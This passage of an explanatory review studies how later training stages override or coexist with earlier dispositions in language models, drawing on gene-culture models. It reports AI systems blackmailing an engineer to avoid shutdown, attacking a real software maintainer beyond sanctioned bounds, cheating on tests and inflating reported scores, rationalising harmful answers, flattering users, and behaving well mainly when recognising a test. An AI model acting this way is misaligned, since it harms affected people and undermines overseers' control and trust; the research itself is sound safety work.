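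Both groups of fine-tuned models almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely. The researchers also tested them on 250 prompts that each met the condition of a rule and asked for the feature that rule governs, such as Bob's job. Models from the constant mixture gave noticeably more probability to wrong answers than the other group did, although the two groups had done about equally well on such prompts before fine-tuning.

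Neither the total number of bad examples nor how recent they were can explain this. The group that did better had seen most of its bad examples just before fine-tuning. It had learned the rules early, from mostly clean data, and it relied more on a connection in the network's first layer between the name and the feature it determines. When Bruijns and colleagues cut this connection, rule-breaking increased more in that group.

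A related experiment suggests why the order matters. Models learned two tasks, copying the first or the last symbol of a string, and were then fine-tuned to refuse one of them. Models that had seen both tasks equally often throughout pretraining also refused the other task in many cases, while models that had seen mostly one task at first rarely did. Switching off one component reduced accuracy on both tasks to around 50 percent in the first kind of model. In the second kind, it reduced accuracy on one task to 2 percent and left the other at 99 percent. The tasks used largely separate parts of the network in the second kind of model, so fine-tuning could change one with little effect on the other.

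These networks are tiny, and only 22 of the 100 trained on an equal mixture learned both copying tasks well enough to include. A large language model learns many overlapping tasks, and it is unclear whether changing the order of its data would separate them as neatly.

### Rewards that oppose earlier training

Dispositions survive much less well when later training rewards their opposite. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They first gave it character training, which teaches a model to follow a written set of principles called a constitution. Theirs had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. They included the last two because these preferences are easy to measure and the original model had neither. Training used documents about the rules,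 example answers, and rewards from a judge that checked answers against the constitution.

The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while still penalising it for answering the same requests in plain form. In models without character training, the share of harmful answers to new rewritten requests rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60 percent by then, and after 120 steps the two kinds of model were about equal.

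A lower starting rate could account for much of this delay. Under the earlier equation for gradient steps, with the same difference in reward, a behaviour that started at about 6 percent would be at 60 percent by the time one that started at 8 percent reached 82 percent. A version of the constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the delay doesn't seem to depend on that rule.

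Character training had more effect on how the models reasoned. The character-trained models preceded 92 percent of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was small. The original model did so for 34 percent. Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the models still remembered the rules but had learned to interpret them narrowly.

A second experiment rewarded models in programming environments where they could cheat on the tests. On new coding tasks that were impossible to pass honestly, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. But on simple writing tasks with an exploitable score, such as a thank-you note marked by counting grateful phrases, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model. The preference for certain cheeses mostly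 survived both kinds of training. The preference for America often faded, even when later training did not oppose it.

Character training thus survived best in behaviour that the new reward did not target. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found it durable because the later rewards in those studies did not favour the opposite behaviour. Their own rewards were deliberately artificial, and they trained only one model, once on each constitution.

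Tice and colleagues' pretraining protected no better against later training that opposed it. When they fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four, including the one that had learned from good examples, began to misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this spread of misbehaviour from a narrow task emergent misalignment. None of the four models was consistently more resistant to it than the others.

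*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master a narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping training early often preserves their earlier behaviour. Where that wasn't enough, stopping at 75 to 87 percent of the progress on the task preserved it.

Earlier training can also weaken the effect of later rewards by limiting what a model tries. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained eleven models to please simulated users, half of whom liked harmful or one-sided answers that suited them. Each model wrote only five answers to each message, so after safety training there could be no harmful answer among them to reinforce. Safe answers could also earn high scores.

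This protection was unreliable. Larger models learned less harmful behaviour when they played a therapist (the rank correlation between size and the measure of harm was −0.84), but more when they acted as a general assistant giving advice (+0.81). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features such as the model's assigned role and whether it had to infer what the user wanted to hear.

### Safety lost while learning to search

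Later training can erode safety training even when its reward doesn't measure safety. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) took Qwen and Llama models that already refused harmful requests and trained them to answer factual questions with a search tool. The questions were harmless, and the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct.

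In ordinary use, the trained models scored within about one percentage point of the originals on refusing harmful requests. When a short prompt made the models search before they could refuse, the trained models' search queries were up to 69.6 percent less safe than the originals', and the trained models often made several harmful searches in a row. Even without the prompt, Llama sent harmful queries in 57 percent of cases when searching the web.

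Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to competing objectives. Earlier training had taught the models to replace a harmful request with a safer query, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime. The new reward favours queries that closely match the question, because they are more likely to find the answer. As training continued, the models answered factual questions more accurately, but their searches under the prompt became less safe.

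The researchers also found a direction in the models' internal activity that controlled how safe the queries were, and training moved the models towards its harmful end. When they added a penalty for moving that way, while still training only on harmless questions, search safety returned to its original level within 200 training steps. The penalty did not reduce accuracy and required only 0.3 percent more computing.

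### How the conditions compare with genes and culture

In the gene-culture models, a conflict lasts partly because both processes keep acting, whereas pretraining exerts no pressure once it ends. A disposition that survives from pretraining is more like a trait that selection no longer maintains, which can remain for a long time if nothing else changes it. The test in which extra training on programming and multiple-choice questions caused no reversion fits this comparison better than the idea that a model springs back to its earlier dispositions.

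Developers can keep an earlier objective active during later training, but whether this works depends on where that objective applies. Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding adherence to their constitution on some of the other prompts while rewarding harmful answers to the mathematics problems. After 120 steps, the character-trained models still gave harmful answers to 65 percent of rewritten requests. Mixing conversations about the constitution into the programming experiment did not reduce cheating. Yang and colleagues' penalty succeeded, probably because it applied to the search queries that the new reward was changing. A training objective scores only the situations that developers include. Genetic selection isn't limited in this way, because reproduction depends on what people do in every part of their lives.

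A KL penalty has the same weakness. It preserves the starting model's influence throughout fine-tuning, but it measures change only on the training prompts. The usual objective for search training includes such a penalty, but on harmless questions it should do little to discourage a harmful query.

Relative speed matters in both gene-culture coevolution and model training, but for different reasons. Culture can stay ahead of genes by producing new variants faster than genes adjust to the old ones. In a single training run, only the later stage is still changing the model, so the result depends on how much it changes before training stops. The character-trained models seemed to have kept part of their resistance after 60 steps, but it was gone after 120. An apparently stable compromise between two stages may therefore be an unfinished replacement. To tell the two apart, developers would have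 to continue the same training and see whether the behaviour kept changing.

Of the concepts in gene-culture models, the strength of selection applies best to training. Later training mostly replaced earlier dispositions when it favoured their opposites, and mostly left them in place otherwise. There are exceptions because all behaviours share the same weights. The preference for America faded without an opposing reward, and search training damaged safety even though the questions were unrelated to safety. None of these experiments shows a reward that favours whichever behaviour is rarer, so they provide no evidence that opposing training stages can balance each other as parents and teachers do in the recursion.

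## When conflicting training produces inconsistencies that others can exploit

Later training often leaves earlier dispositions in place, so a model can finish training with one disposition in ordinary conversation and the opposite one during long tasks. If the difference remains, people who can choose which situation the model faces may be able to exploit it.

### Sensitivity to context and conflict between contexts

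A model should behave differently in different contexts. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built pairs of tasks in which a model completes jobs partly with its own computing and partly by calling an outside service. The jobs and the score are identical within a pair, but one version permits more calls than the other. A model that makes extra calls only where it has permission is following the same rule in both versions, which is to stay within the permitted number of calls.

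Two behaviours conflict when their contexts differ only in ways that don't matter. If a user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the belief is just as false in a casual chat as in an exam, so no obvious rule justifies a model agreeing in one and correcting the user in the other. People can disagree about which differences matter. A novelist whose story makes Sydney the capital has a good reason to want the model to agree. The clearest conflicts are those in which a model states a rule when asked but breaks it when it acts, because we can judge its behaviour by its own answer.

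A stable inconsistency is a conflict of this kind that further training of the same kind does not remove.

### Three conditions for a lasting conflict

Such a conflict should be likely when the training stages score behaviour in different contexts, the model can tell those contexts apart, and no stage scores behaviour in the two contexts together. This is an inference from how training works, and none of the experiments described below varies all three conditions.

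A made-up example shows why more training may not help. Let $x$ be a model's caution in conversation and $y$ its caution during tasks, both starting at 0. Suppose any change in one context carries over to the other at a fraction $r$ of its size. Safety training on conversations raises $x$ to 1. Training on tasks then lowers $y$ back to 0, because caution slows the work down.

With $r = 0.6$, safety training raises $x$ to 1 and $y$ to 0.6. Task training brings $y$ back to 0, which lowers $x$ by 0.36 to 0.64. A second round of both ends with $x$ at 0.87 and $y$ at 0, and a third with $x$ at 0.95. In general,

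$$\text{gap after } n \text{ rounds} = 1 - r^{2n}$$

| Carry-over between contexts | Gap after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If training in one context carries over completely to the other, the model treats the two contexts as one, and the last training stage determines its behaviour in both. If carry-over is less than complete, repeating the same training makes the model more inconsistent, because each round teaches it to separate the contexts a little further. Once $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, the model gets the highest possible score in both stages, so neither stage changes it further.

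This stability requires neither an advantage for rare behaviour, which the mixtures of parents' and teachers' influence depended on, nor large opposed contributions that cancel out. How much a change in one task carries over to another can depend on a model's history. In the curriculum study by Bruijns and colleagues, small networks that had learned mostly one task at first could later change their behaviour on one task with little effect on the other.

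To see what the third condition does, suppose that developers train on both scores at once and add a penalty of $k(x-y)^2$ for any difference between the contexts. The total is then

$$-(x-1)^2 - y^2 - k(x-y)^2$$

and it is highest when the gap is $1/(1+2k)$. With $k = 1$ the gap is a third, and with $k = 10$ it is about 0.05. As the gap closes, $x$ and $y$ both approach 0.5. The penalty depends only on the difference between them, so it makes the model consistent without favouring the more desirable behaviour.

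### Safety training that covered only conversation

Anthropic's Claude 4 models may be an example of a conflict between contexts. In tests with fictional scenarios, they sometimes used their tools to do serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the harmlessness training for these models consisted of conversations without tools.

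Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training on other skills. They now think the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which left the models to rely on what they had learned about AI characters in stories during pretraining. In their experiments, further reinforcement learning for harmlessness made models behave better, which counts against the idea that the rewards caused the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the name alone could affect whether the model behaved as it had learned to in safety training.

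Models trained on documents about Claude's principles showed a smaller inconsistency. They answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think, and a gap remained even in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

The same research shows that safety training on conversations alone can improve behaviour with tools. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model used no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. In tests where it had both, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent. Without a final step that rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate fell only to 19 percent.

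Separate scoring therefore allows an inconsistency but does not guarantee one. Carry-over is a fixed number in the example above, but here it depended heavily on the content of the conversations. Advice with well-explained reasons carried over to tool use, while less carefully written advice on the same dilemmas mostly did not.

### Stating one rule and following another

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a sharper conflict in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a Charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns with no mention of price, or it can maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

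Researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens that included documents about clerks who follow the Charter. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew. On test assignments where the two pointed to different crews, the model followed the Charter 90 percent of the time.

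In a second version, the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with assignments in which the clerk violated the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model trained on this mixture followed the Charter 13 percent of the time and chose the cheapest crew 82 percent of the time.

However, an owner who only interviewed the two models could not have told which one would follow the Charter. They did about equally well in a multiple-choice quiz on it, and they recited about the same number of its criteria when asked how they would pick a crew. They were also about equally likely to favour rules over profit in general questions, such as whether to give an order to a supplier who is owed it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one.

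The model's answers to the general questions are weak evidence of a contradiction, since someone might sensibly put fairness first with suppliers and price first with ships. The criteria it recites are stronger evidence, because they are about a particular choice and the model doesn't follow them when it makes that choice.

This result fits the proposed conditions well. Fine-tuning on the 164 examples scored the model's assignments but not what it said about the Charter, and a question about the rules looks quite different from a list of crews and prices. But Baines and colleagues did not continue the same fine-tuning to see whether the conflict lasted. If the proposed conditions are right, it would last, because more assignments of the same kind would still leave the conversations unscored.

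Two percent of the examples could outweigh so much midtraining because they were the only ones that distinguished the two rules, and they all favoured price. The other 8,028 examples fitted both rules, so they gave the model no reason to prefer either.

The midtraining also kept some of its effect, although the conflicting examples outweighed it. A comparison model, midtrained on unrelated text, followed the Charter 37 percent of the time after the first kind of fine-tuning and 5 percent after the second. The advantage from midtraining on text about the Charter, measured in log-odds, fell from about 2.7 to about 1.0.

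Balanced evidence also weakened the earlier disposition. Baines and colleagues tried a mixture in which 10 percent of the examples favoured the Charter, 10 percent favoured price and the rest were consistent with both. A Bayesian learner choosing between the two rules would have kept its initial preference, but most of the effect of midtraining disappeared. Perhaps the model learned to imitate the mixture instead of inferring which single rule had produced it.

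A different model showed a similar split after reinforcement learning on assignments where both rules agreed. In its written reasoning, the model often used the Charter to narrow down the choice, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in midtraining, but then picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them. Most of their results come from a single training run in an invented world, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

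A gap between stated judgement and action has also appeared in a leading commercial model. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

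Mythos 5 had described its targets as characters in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* whether better information would have stopped the model. They started from a summary of its work just before the attack, the kind that lets an agent continue a long task without its full history. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. From the same summary, they either let the model continue with simulated tools for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

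With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in conditions where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models clearly showed this gap between their answers and their actions.

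The direct question may explain some of the difference, because it makes harm the topic, while a long technical task may not bring it up. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that included an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. The explicit prohibition usually worked, which suggests that the models could act on a limit when the context stated it prominently enough. The difference may therefore come more from the models failing to apply their judgement during the task than from two settled dispositions with opposite aims.

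Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for continuing. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Similarly, Khursheed and colleagues' models kept their rule against harm but argued that it did not apply. A model can hold on to a rule in conversation but break it in practice if it classifies the same case differently in the two contexts.

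Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this, and doing so would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. The incident is therefore good evidence of an inconsistency but only suggestive evidence about its cause.

### When breaking a rule pays

In the tests of the Charter, no instruction in the task itself told the model which rule to follow. Shen studied a more direct conflict, in which the instructions state a limit and the reward favours breaking it. Let $V$ be the value that the reward gives to a way of doing the task. Each conflict task has at least one acceptable solution within the limit, but

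$$\max_{\text{within the limit}} V \;<\; \max_{\text{outside the limit}} V$$

so some violation earns more than any solution that respects the limit. Shen checked this by running an example of each. This check makes it possible to say that a violation was profitable, and not merely careless.

Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning. In one run, only a quarter of the tasks contained a conflict, but the rate of profitable violations on the task with the outside service reached 97.9 percent after 128 training updates.

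A minority of conflict tasks can have such a large effect because the extra calls earn the same reward whether the task permits them or they break the limit. A model that always makes the calls therefore gets the highest reward in both versions of the task, and training on this reward doesn't teach it to check whether the calls are permitted.

Only some of the violations came with useful work. With the outside service, the model completed more jobs by exceeding its allowance. But in a software-repair task whose score depended on a report, training brought the reported score close to its maximum while actual progress on the repair declined.

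These experiments don't meet the first condition, because the reward scores behaviour in the context where the limit applies. The outcome was also closer to a replacement than to a split, since the models largely stopped respecting the limit in the task. If a trained model still said the limit was binding when asked, it would have the same kind of inconsistency as the Charter clerk, but Shen didn't measure what the models said about the rules, only what they did.

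### How someone can profit from an inconsistency

An inconsistency is exploitable if someone who controls the context can gain from it. It can also do harm without being exploitable. For example, nobody outside the test steered Mythos 5 into its attack or gained from the attack.

People who try to get around a model's safeguards often look for contexts in which its safety training works less well. Sometimes choosing one such context is enough to succeed.

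Repeated choices can be more costly. Suppose an AI clerk has to book either crew A, the fairer choice, or crew B, the cheaper one. The clerk prefers A when a message presents the booking as a question of policy, and B when a message presents it as a form to fill in. In either case, it will pay 1 coin to change to the crew it prefers.

A broker who writes the messages and collects the fees can exploit this. If the clerk starts with B, the broker sends the policy message, and the clerk pays 1 coin to change to A. The broker then sends the form, and the clerk pays another coin to go back to B. The clerk now has its original booking and 2 fewer coins, and ten such cycles cost it 20 coins. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

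Each payment is reasonable given the clerk's preference at the time, so checking the trades one by one would reveal nothing wrong. The fee can also be higher than 1 coin. If having A instead of B is worth 3 coins to the clerk under the first framing, and having B instead of A is worth 1.5 under the second, the broker can take almost 4.5 coins per cycle by charging slightly less than each trade is worth to the clerk.

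Unreliable preferences slow the money pump but may not stop it. Suppose the clerk accepts the first offer only half the time and the second only a fifth of the time. The broker then needs an average of two attempts for the first change and five for the second, so ten cycles take an average of 70 offers, and the clerk still loses 20 coins. A clerk that chose at random could lose money in the same way, so a successful pump would not prove that the clerk's training stages had conflicted.

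The broker needs several things to go right. The clerk must be willing to pay in both directions, the broker must control the framing, and nothing may connect one trade to the next. Removing any of these stops the losses or limits them:

- A clerk that keeps a record of its trades can refuse to pay to undo one, which limits its loss to a single coin. A language model that starts every conversation afresh lacks this protection unless other software supplies the record.
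- The clerk's owner can translate every offer into one standard form before the model sees it. The broker then no longer chooses the framing.
- A spending limit of 5 coins ends the trading after five changes, although the clerk remains just as inconsistent.

Training could also remove the problem by scoring the clerk's balance after a whole series of trades, so that one score covered both framings. The clerk could then improve its balance by learning to reliably decline just one of the two changes, either of which would be enough to stop the pump.

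None of the experiments described here offered a model such a series of trades, so the example shows only what an inconsistency would make possible. Baines and colleagues did find that midtraining lowered two measures of how coherent GLM-4.5-Air's preferences were. One of them, order consistency, measures whether the model makes the same choice when the options are reordered. If it doesn't, whoever sets the order has some influence over the result, but a profitable money pump would also require the model to pay to switch between options.

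### Scoring the contexts together

The most direct remedy is to make one score cover both the task and the limits on it. Shen did this by subtracting a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the record of the model's actions showed a violation. For the best permitted solution to earn more than the best violation, the penalty must satisfy

$$\lambda \;>\; \max_{\text{outside the limit}} V \;-\; \max_{\text{within the limit}} V$$

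If the best violation is worth 0.9 and the best permitted solution 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 makes the violation worth less than the permitted solution. Shen used a penalty of 1.

The penalty reduced violations, even on tasks unlike those in training. Shen trained models on tasks about limited resources and tested them on 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence changed during the task. A model trained on task reward alone finished without any violation 53.1 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for a model trained with the penalty. Both completed all the real work. The model trained with the penalty also adapted when its permissions widened, so it had not simply learned to avoid certain actions. The penalty only partly corrected models that had already learned to break the rules.

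Shen's programs could detect every violation because the rules were part of the simulated environment, but real checks miss some. If a check catches a violation with probability $q$, the average penalty is $q\lambda$. With a one-in-five chance of detection, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1.5 to outweigh a difference of 0.3. If the check never catches a certain kind of violation, that kind goes unpunished however large $\lambda$ is.

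Developers also have to include the right contexts in training. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to some of their harmlessness training, although the requests didn't call for them. This made models improve faster on the tests with tools, but the gain was modest. Training on scenarios very similar to the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on a separate, broader set of measures, so such training can hide an inconsistency from the people looking for it.

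The Charter experiments had a similar limit. When every fine-tuning example favoured the Charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed the five rules in those examples almost perfectly. Two other Charter rules appeared in midtraining but never decided a fine-tuning example. The model followed these only 53 percent of the time, though this was still more than the 19 percent for a model without the Charter midtraining.

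Developers can't score every context, because just 20 features that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations. They therefore depend on good behaviour carrying over to the contexts they don't score. One way to improve behaviour in contexts that safety training doesn't reach is to change what the model defaults to. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

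Developers can also remove the rewards that cause a conflict. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. It also admits that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe, and it has added tests for this behaviour.

More tests may not settle the matter if a model can distinguish tests from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues found no attacks to analyse from Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model. After reading its reasoning, they thought this might be partly because it more often considered that it might be in an alignment test, which generally led it not to attack. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, further tests that it recognises won't show how it behaves in real use. Developers would have to make the tests harder to recognise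 or score records of real use.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training is meant to avoid the need to judge behaviour in every context. It trains a model to give similar answers to different versions of a question, or across repeated attempts, using the model's own output as the target instead of human labels. One method has the model write three answers to each prompt, then trains it on the one to which it assigned the highest average log-probability per token. Another takes the model's answer to a plain question and trains it to give the same answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue.

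This should reduce inconsistency, but a consistent model can still behave badly. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some had learned to cheat on their scoring, and others gave harmful answers after training on bad advice in a narrow area. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and they also confirmed wrong ones. The last group relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

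Consistency training usually reduced cheating and harmful answers. The best methods reduced cheating in 80 percent of runs and harmful answers in about 75 percent. The training had no clear effect on the models trained on restaurant reviews. Sycophancy usually got worse, decreasing in only 12 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the method. These figures show how often a behaviour increased or decreased, not by how much.

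Africa and Mani's explanation is that pressure to agree weakens behaviour that varies from one attempt or wording to the next and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. Majority voting, which is simpler than any of their methods, shows how this could happen. Suppose a model writes three answers to each question and then learns to reproduce the version that most of them share. If a bad answer has probability $p$, its new probability is

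$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

A bad answer that starts at 30 percent falls to 22 percent after one round and 12 percent after two, while one that starts at 60 percent rises to 65 and then 72 percent. The same arithmetic applies when people each copy the majority of three others. This is a form of biased transmission that makes common variants more common whatever their merits.

Africa and Mani prove a more general result for methods that choose the highest-scoring of several answers. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, selection makes bad behaviour more common, and the effect grows with the number of answers to choose from. The effect reverses if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be bad. This is close to Shapira and colleagues' result that the change in a behaviour depends on its covariance with the reward, except that the score is the model's own confidence, or another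 measure of agreement, instead of human approval.

Africa and Mani found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers, without choosing among them, explained much of the fall in cheating and harmful answers. Selection was not the main cause of most of the changes, but selection and self-revision contributed more to the rise in sycophancy.

Developers can check for one of these dangers in advance by measuring whether the answers a method would select tend to be worse. If they don't, selection should do little harm, but training on the model's own answers may still change its behaviour.

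## How one model generation shapes the training of the next

Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, including some of the answers people have published and others the developers generated for training. This creates the two-way adjustment that a single training run lacks, because the next model's pretraining text can contain answers that the last model's fine-tuning favoured. People may also judge the next model's answers differently because they have been reading the last model's answers.

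### What users' choices do to the next model

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user can enlarge a favourite. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when models are repeatedly trained this way.

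Suppose the current model produces output $x$ with probability $p_t(x)$. It makes $K$ candidates, and a user picks one of them. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to its appeal, $v = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward the user attaches to it. For $x$ to be the pick, it must appear in one of the $K$ positions and beat the other candidates. All positions are alike, so the total probability is $K$ times the probability for one position:

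$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_K(x), \qquad H_K(x) = \mathrm{E}\left[\frac{K\,v(x)}{v(x) + v(y_2) + \dots + v(y_K)}\right]$$

The average runs over the other $K-1$ candidates, $y_2$ to $y_K$. The curation operator, $H_K$, measures how much more common an output becomes in one round. The equation assumes the next model reproduces the picks in exactly the right proportions.

To see what happens with many candidates, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $K$. The bottom becomes $v(x)/K$ plus a sum that approaches the average of $v$ over the model's outputs. The first part shrinks to nothing as $K$ grows, which leaves

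$$H_\infty(x) = \frac{v(x)}{\mathrm{E}[v]} = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathrm{E}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the exponential tilt with $\beta = 1$. Each further round multiplies by $e^r$, so $t$ rounds have the same effect as preference fine-tuning with $\beta = 1/t$. The new model is trained only to imitate the text or pictures it receives, without rewards or rejected candidates. People's preferences can therefore enter a model through its pretraining loss, before anyone fine-tunes it.

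The effect is weaker with fewer candidates. $H_K$ is always less than $K$, so with two candidates no output can more than double its share in a round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any $K$ of at least 2, the average of $e^r$ keeps rising as long as rewards vary, and that the variation eventually disappears. As the number of candidates grows, the rise in one round approaches the variance of $e^r$ divided by its average. This is the selection part of the Price equation, with $e^r$ as both the trait and the fitness.

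### An illustration with fixed preferences

In an example with invented numbers, a model flatters the writers of weak essays in 20 percent of its answers, and users favour a flattering answer over a candid one by 1.5 to 1. Each new model trains only on the answers that users picked from the previous model. The odds of flattery start at 0.25 and, with many candidate answers, grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. After ten rounds they are $0.25 \times 1.5^{10}$, or about 14.4, so about 94 percent of answers are flattering.

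Now suppose that half of each round's training data is reference text, a fixed collection in which flattery stays at 20 percent. If $p$ is the current share of flattering answers, the next share is

$$p' = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times \frac{1.5\,p}{1 + 0.5\,p}$$

Setting $p' = p$ gives $p^2 + 0.4p - 0.2 = 0$, so flattery settles at about 29 percent.

| Round | Picks only, many candidates | Picks only, two candidates | Half reference text, many candidates |
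|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% | 26% |
| 5 | 65% | 39% | 28% |
| 10 | 94% | 64% | 29% |
| Long run | 100% | 100% | 29% |

Flattery settles at 50 percent if a quarter of the data is reference text, but at 77 percent if only a tenth is. These mixtures last for much the same reason as some of those in the recursion for learning from teachers, which also averages two sources. Here, however, one source, the reference text, never responds to the current population, like steady immigration from a country whose customs don't change.

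Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on the drift for models that start from the reference distribution. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of picked outputs to reference data and $K$ is the number of candidates in each choice, no output ever becomes more than $1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$ times as common as it is in the reference data. With Midjourney's four candidates, the guarantee applies only if picked outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data. If they make up a sixth, no output becomes more than 2.5 times as common as it is in the reference data.

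They also tested the theory on a model that generates small pictures in ten classes, such as planes, cats and frogs. A classifier took the place of users. When it rewarded pictures that looked like planes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whichever class it recognised. The classes still became steadily less equally represented, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two-thirds of the data was real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equally represented and the average reward rose before levelling off.

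### When users' preferences change too

In these calculations users keep the same tastes forever. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the users change as well. They describe each output by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as how formal or humorous a text is, and users' preferences by a list of weights $u_t$ on those features. The reward for an output is $\tau\,u_t\cdot\varphi(x)$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply users discriminate. In slightly changed notation, their two update equations are

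$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_K(x)\,p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,q(x)$$

$$u_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,u_t + \delta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

In the first, $\eta$ is the share of training data that users picked from the previous model's output. The rest is reference data, in which output $x$ has probability $q(x)$. In the second, $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$ is the average features of the new model's output, and users move a fraction $\delta$ of the way towards it each round.

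If all the data comes from users' picks ($\eta = 1$), the system can reach an equilibrium in which the model produces only one output, which can be any of them, and users' preferences match it exactly. A mixture can last only if users value every output in it equally, and even then a small disturbance may shift the proportions.

Which output wins depends on the starting point and on whether the model or its users change faster. Suppose a model gives answer A 80 percent of the time, while users favour an unrelated answer B by about 1.65 to 1. Under these equations, with $\tau = 1$ and many candidates, B takes over if users' preferences move 1 percent of the way towards the model's output each round. If they move halfway, users come to like A before their choices have removed it from the model, and A takes over.

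In the earlier example of mutual adjustment, each side had its own optimum, and they ended up pushing against each other. Users in this model have no fixed optimum, so the conflict ends in agreement. Users surveyed at the end would say they were satisfied even if they had done all the adjusting.

Wei and colleagues write that an output with even a slight advantage eventually dominates, but their theorem guarantees this only if the system starts close to that end state. For outputs with non-negative features, as in their experiments, the guarantee requires that the output already make up more than 87.5 percent of what the model produces and that users' preferences already nearly match it.

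They also prove that enough reference data leaves a single equilibrium, which the system reaches from any starting point. Their proof requires almost all of the data to be reference data. At $\tau = 1$, users' picks may make up at most about 0.3 percent of the data, and at $\tau = 5$, the value in their experiments, less than one part in ten billion. They call these bounds conservative, and a simple case confirms it. With two unrelated outputs that are equally common in the reference data, $\tau = 5$ and many candidates, their equations give a single equilibrium if reference data makes up more than about 71 percent of the total. If it makes up only half, neither output takes over completely, but one settles at about 73 percent, and the starting point determines which.

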